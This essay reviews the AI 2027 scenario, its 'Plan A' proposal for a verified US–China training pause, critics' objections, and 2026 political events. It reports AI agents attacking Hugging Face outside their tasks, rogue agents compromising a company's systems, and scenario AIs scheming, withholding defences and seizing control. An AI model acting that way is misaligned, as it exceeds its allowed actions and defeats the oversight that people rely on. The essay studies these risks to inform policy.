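In the story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the act is useful but leaves the race unchanged. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates argue over whether to race, sabotage China, slow down a little, make a deal or stop altogether. The story doesn't specify who wins, but the winner carries out the plan they campaigned on.

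Alarming incidents add to the pressure. Alexander describes a series of "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model that drew an unusually strong response from the US government earlier in 2026. They convince the government that it is losing control of events. But analysts keep insisting that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it, as Speaker A also argued in Karnofsky's story. A joint slowdown would address this objection, and in 2029 the new President proposes one.

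China accepts because it has had the same worries, including job losses, social unrest and an AI that nobody can control. It also fears what the United States might do to it after reaching superintelligence first. Alexander adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

The two governments agree to pause all new training of AI models, while people keep using existing ones. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers, including chip factories, declare major purchases and sales. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites and fits devices that can detect new training. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the agreement.

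Neither government has to trust the other. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide easily. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that a country secretly using the few chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Later, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of the other's military. Both countries would expect to lose these data centres if the deal collapsed, so neither could use them to race ahead.

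Research starts again in 2030, more slowly and almost entirely in public, so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods. In 2035, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, the countries pause again and spend the following years learning how to make more powerful AIs safe. Larsen told Axios that the aim is to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

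The team doesn't recommend a total halt, mainly because it expects such a deal to break down. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years and that the last US–Russian treaty limiting nuclear weapons expired in 2026. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the race would restart with less safety research done than under Plan A. Still, the team is sympathetic to a halt and says it might be the better plan.

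### How likely the authors think Plan A is

Hamamoto reports that five of the six authors estimated the chance of Plan A happening, with answers ranging from 3 to 15 per cent. All five think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course, with estimates from 25 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo has since revised his estimate for Plan A.

Lifland separately estimated how well each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. He gives Plan A, which his team recommends, a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AIs, compared with 25 per cent for racing. He puts the chance of what he calls a great future at 42 per cent under Plan A and 10 per cent under racing. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing.

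### What differs from AI 2027

In AI 2027, the government has to decide whether one particular AI is scheming, and its main evidence is a leaked memo that doesn't prove it. Steven's version adds four deaths that everyone can understand, but officials still have to decide in October whether Agent-4 is scheming. Plan A pauses every new training run, so nobody has to show that a specific model is dangerous.

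Shutting down one AI system is a smaller sacrifice when other companies have similar ones. OpenBrain's committee had to consider giving up the only leading American system, whereas Steven's President could shut one down, keep another and have each examine the other. Steven expects close competition to make companies more reluctant to slow down, but also to give the public earlier access to powerful AIs and improve the odds that at least one company gets alignment right. In Plan A, open research lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up, so no single company's decision matters as much.

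It is harder to tell how much official competence contributes. Steven changed several assumptions at once, and the story still ended much like the slowdown version of AI 2027, with a treaty negotiated by AIs and a world government led by the United States. This surprised Steven, who couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination. Plan A doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that the United States has good judgement.

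The scenarios differ most in how much time officials have. In Steven's scenario, officials have about a month between the leak and Agent-4's public release, and they use it fairly well. In Plan A, the President acts before AIs have fully automated AI research. Lifland estimates that getting from AIs that can automate coding to AIs that could take over would then take about six years, compared with one year in a race. With that much time, officials who got an ambiguous result from a week of tests could order more tests.

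## Are the scenarios' assumptions about governments realistic?

*AI 2027* assumes that American leaders fear China more than they fear their own AI, that the public learns of the danger late, and that the rest of society has few defenses. Plan A assumes a president who takes good advice. Critics dispute all four assumptions. In 2026, governments had real warnings to respond to.

### Does fear of China outweigh fear at home?

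In AI 2027, the usual argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise drafts of Plan A, thinks the project's scenarios misjudge both the American and Chinese governments. He expects AI to cause serious political conflict inside each country well before superintelligence, and expects this conflict to make leaders cautious. Republicans already fear that technology companies will censor them, Democrats fear the power of owners such as Elon Musk, and the Chinese Communist Party worries about losing control of its population. He points out that Americans were bitterly divided over domestic questions such as civil rights during the Cold War, and that the United States never competed with the Soviet Union as hard as it could have.

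Ngo also thinks that stories about a race can help cause one. If every scenario treats racing as the default, an official who proposes restraint looks naive. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that Ngo may be right. His team wrote about a race with China because policymakers in Washington already thought in those terms, and it wanted to offer them a way out.

At least one senior US official, Vice President JD Vance, has said he read AI 2027. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo. Later that month, Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, and said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. The same worry prevails in AI 2027's race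 ending, but Vance could easily have had it before reading the scenario.

JD Vance was less open to slowing AI development in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Vance rejected the idea and called the companies' request for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). President Trump described the campaign as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option. In AI 2027, by contrast, European leaders and China both call for a pause once they learn about Agent-4.

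American officials gave two incompatible accounts of the race. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned *Global Times*. Two weeks later, Trump explained why he had not wanted to cooperate much with China: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, NPR, 2026). The dialogue in AI 2027 has held up well on this point, since OpenBrain's leaders argue first that their lead is too small to risk and then that they are winning.

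But there was also plenty of fear at home. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were due to speak at the same AI conference in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). People in both parties were also fighting the construction of data centres near their homes. This pressure had not changed White House policy by the autumn. Ngo's prediction could still come true, because it concerns much greater disruption than Americans had experienced by then. But he may have underestimated one kind of domestic fear, the distrust of AI companies. Vance expressed this distrust in his "Trojan horse" remark and used it as a reason to reject regulation.

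Relations with China were slightly better than in AI 2027, where American officials did not pursue a Chinese proposal for arms control. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two governments held talks on AI during the visit. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

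Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about where to start. In July 2026, he told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. He also told Lawfare he regretted that nothing important happens in Plan A before the deal with China. Kokotajlo thinks Beijing is more likely to agree once Washington has a working version of the rules, while China hawks say that regulation at home must wait for Beijing. If he is right about how much China depends on American research, slowing down would shrink the American lead by less than Johnson suggests, at least until Chinese companies can advance on their own.

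### Would the public find out late, through one leak?

In *AI 2027*, the public and most officials learn about the danger from a single leaked memo in October 2027. *Inference Magazine*'s review considers this much secrecy unlikely because AI companies have to sell good models to pay for their research, so everyone would have a better idea of what AI can do. Governments that knew they were uninformed would also be alarmed, and the reviewer doubts that they would remain as uninvolved as they are in the story.

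The warnings of 2026 came from several sources, and most were public. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that about a thousand agents took part. He told senators that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and that they had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. Around the same time, more than 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development.

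In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *TIME* ran a cover story on the industry's alarm, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could not be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei confirmed part of this six days later. He wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

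AI 2027 therefore seems to have been wrong about the single leak, but closer to the truth about who holds the evidence. Kokotajlo told the Senate that there had been several rogue groups of agents, at least one of which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI allowed METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to investigate only one incident and gave it six days on the premises. The public knew that something had gone wrong, but outsiders couldn't find out how often or why.

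#### How Washington responded

The US government's most forceful act of 2026 came before any of these warnings. In June, it pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to commentator Michael Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). This is evidence that Washington can act quickly. But taking a model off the market keeps it from customers, while the danger in AI 2027 comes from a model that OpenBrain uses internally to build its successor.

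After the attack on Hugging Face, the responses were mostly inquiries and promises:

- In early September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI.
- On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".
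- On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs.
- In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported.
- On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web.

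On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. He also proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee has to vote for any delay, and its members know that they might lose their lead during a two-month inquiry. Under Amodei's rule, a delay of that length would be automatic and apply to every American company, but not to Chinese ones.

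VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December. People noticed the warnings of 2026 and many believed them, but the five-step process from warning to response failed at the step where someone with power had to act.

Democratic senator Mark Warner's explanation was that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." ABC News points out that Congress and the White House moved quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. Those crises were already ruining or killing people, while the attack on Hugging Face did neither. Warner's remark fits Steven's scenario, in which Congress passes a law only after four hospital patients die, better than the idea that a worrying document would be enough to prompt action.

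#### When companies ask for limits

The politics of 2026 also reversed parts of AI 2027. OpenBrain's leaders want to continue in the scenario while frightened researchers want to stop, but in 2026 the heads of the leading companies asked for limits and the President refused to impose them. By late October, lawmakers and the White House had come to see AI executives as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). A warning from someone selling the product is easy to dismiss as a sales tactic or an attempt to keep out competitors.

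David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are shaping the rules to suit themselves. He argues that a big company with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but a small company with many custom models can't. Safety advocates respond that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them.

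Kokotajlo's proposal to the Senate largely avoids this objection. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggests reducing this to perhaps 10 per cent, a fifth of the present amount. By the rough rule he gave Lawfare, that a tenth of the computing power gives about a third of the speed, research would slow to a little under half its current pace. The limit would mostly burden the companies that are asking for regulation. Kokotajlo also proposes testing their sincerity by measuring whether their progress towards automating AI research slows, and he told senators that it hadn't yet.

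#### How far the comparison goes

The real warnings differ in kind from the memo in AI 2027, which alleges that a particular AI is scheming. Outsiders could see the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation reflected one person's judgement, and the November report described what employees believed about unreleased models. That report is most like the memo because it concerns systems the public can't examine, but it doesn't show that any of them is scheming.

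The timing also differs. By October 2027 in the story, AIs do almost all of OpenBrain's research, and a committee has weeks to decide. In 2026, AIs were writing nearly all the code at the leading companies but had not taken over the whole research process, so officials could still believe they had time. The US government's inaction in 2026 is some evidence of how it treats ambiguous warnings when waiting seems to carry little risk, but weaker evidence of what a president would do if told that the country's best AI was probably working against it.

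Kokotajlo became slightly more hopeful after the attack on Hugging Face. By August, he had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for a full-speed race from 30 to 20 per cent. He made those changes before Trump rejected a slowdown in September.

### Does the rest of society stand still?

In *My response to AI 2027* (10 July 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the race ending becomes almost godlike while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely changes. The same story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that a society with that much technology could also protect itself. His objection applies whether or not leaders are wise.

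Buterin's main example is the biological attack that kills nearly everyone in the race ending. He suggests that better air filtering could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and simple improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together would cut it by a factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others when nobody is immune, so with all three defences the average would fall below one and the outbreak would die out. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an AI that was already powerful might decide not to risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

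Governments would need to prepare in advance. Buterin wants local authorities to run their own physical security so that one AI can't control all of it. He also wants politicians and civil servants to have AIs that are loyal to them and can check what a more powerful AI tells them. Giving officials these AIs is more achievable than protecting the whole population from manipulation, because far fewer people need them. His argument also counts against the President's decision in the slowdown ending to close OpenBrain's rivals and give OpenBrain most of their computing power. If the surviving AI turned out to be misaligned, the government would already have shut down the alternatives.

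Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. The most powerful AIs would also have the trust of the company and the government, and could use that trust to merge or ruin their rivals. He thinks a well-behaved AI probably could not overcome even a six-month lead. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expects aligning it to set a company back more than three months.

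Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the discussion, found a six-month delay less worrying, because building factories and weapons takes years even for a very capable AI. To catch an AI that was holding back useful defences, he suggested asking human experts for their 50 best ideas, asking the AI for its own, and looking for good ideas that the AI left out. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything. He said outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI should make to limit its own power, and nobody treats the ones it hasn't made as proof of bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that OpenAI would respond if the US government and most of civil society demanded the reforms together. Kokotajlo accepted that a company united in distrust of its AI would be in a different position. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't.

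Buterin's objection is strongest against how easily the AI kills everyone in AI 2027. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story and that slower progress would leave more time to build defences. But a government that trusts the AI has no reason to build defences against it, and in the story the government loses control while it still trusts Agent-5, well before the attack.

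Events since then give each of them some support. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a close race, so no company has OpenBrain's lead, and officials could in principle use one company's AI to check another's, though they don't seem ready to. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress. Even the experts who would advise governments are losing touch with the details. In his testimony, Kokotajlo quoted the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who said he barely looks at raw code any more and struggles to engage deeply with the models' explanations. A government that relied on such experts would get much of its information from the AIs.

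### Can a plan assume a wise government?

Plan A assumes that the President wants a deal with China and can deliver one. Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't "simply stipulate the political transformation" that the policy needs. He notes that the Plan A team's own analysis gives the deal roughly a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

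The team responds that Plan A is a recommendation. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that people can't sensibly regulate AI or react to events unless they know what they are aiming for. This is a good answer to the criticism that Plan A is a bad forecast, because an unlikely plan can still be the best available, and people can't judge whether it is worth fighting for until someone has described it.

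Friedman's objection would apply even under a wise US president, because private companies own the AI laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear disputes over property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct industry more easily but is poorly suited to allowing outside audits. In Friedman's view, Plan A depicts each country as having the other's strengths. Plan A also goes from prototypes to worldwide monitoring of AI chips in about three years, although important parts of the work have not started or are behind schedule, according to the team's own assessment.

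He also doubts that the two countries could agree on terms that both would find worth keeping, even though inspectors could tell each whether the other was cheating. Plan A attracts China by sharing research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the terms Washington would be most likely to refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

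Kokotajlo's best reply is that the lead is worth less than it looks. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks it more likely than not that AIs built under current conditions would. Superintelligence could also be very useful to a president who wants to become a dictator, while nuclear weapons are of little use for that. If he is right, the United States would be giving up something that endangers it, and Americans would have domestic reasons to want the deal. The deal then depends on whether American leaders believe in the danger. Trump was treating the lead as a pure advantage when he asked on 29 September why he would want to do anything while America was leading.

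*Inference Magazine*'s reviewer makes the opposite complaint about AI 2027, that it depends on reckless leaders. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" when Agent-5 offers a decisive victory over China. He argues that real great powers would fear anything that upset nuclear deterrence, because the other side might strike first. Trump's public confidence makes this reaction look less far-fetched, though what a president tells reporters is a poor guide to what he would do if his generals warned of war. The reviewer also finds it hard to say what a responsible leader should do, since there are sensible arguments against every option. If so, even a wise president might not choose Plan A.

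Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. This is close to Kokotajlo's revised view that regulation should begin at home. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is one such step, but as of early December the United States still had no law to go with it.
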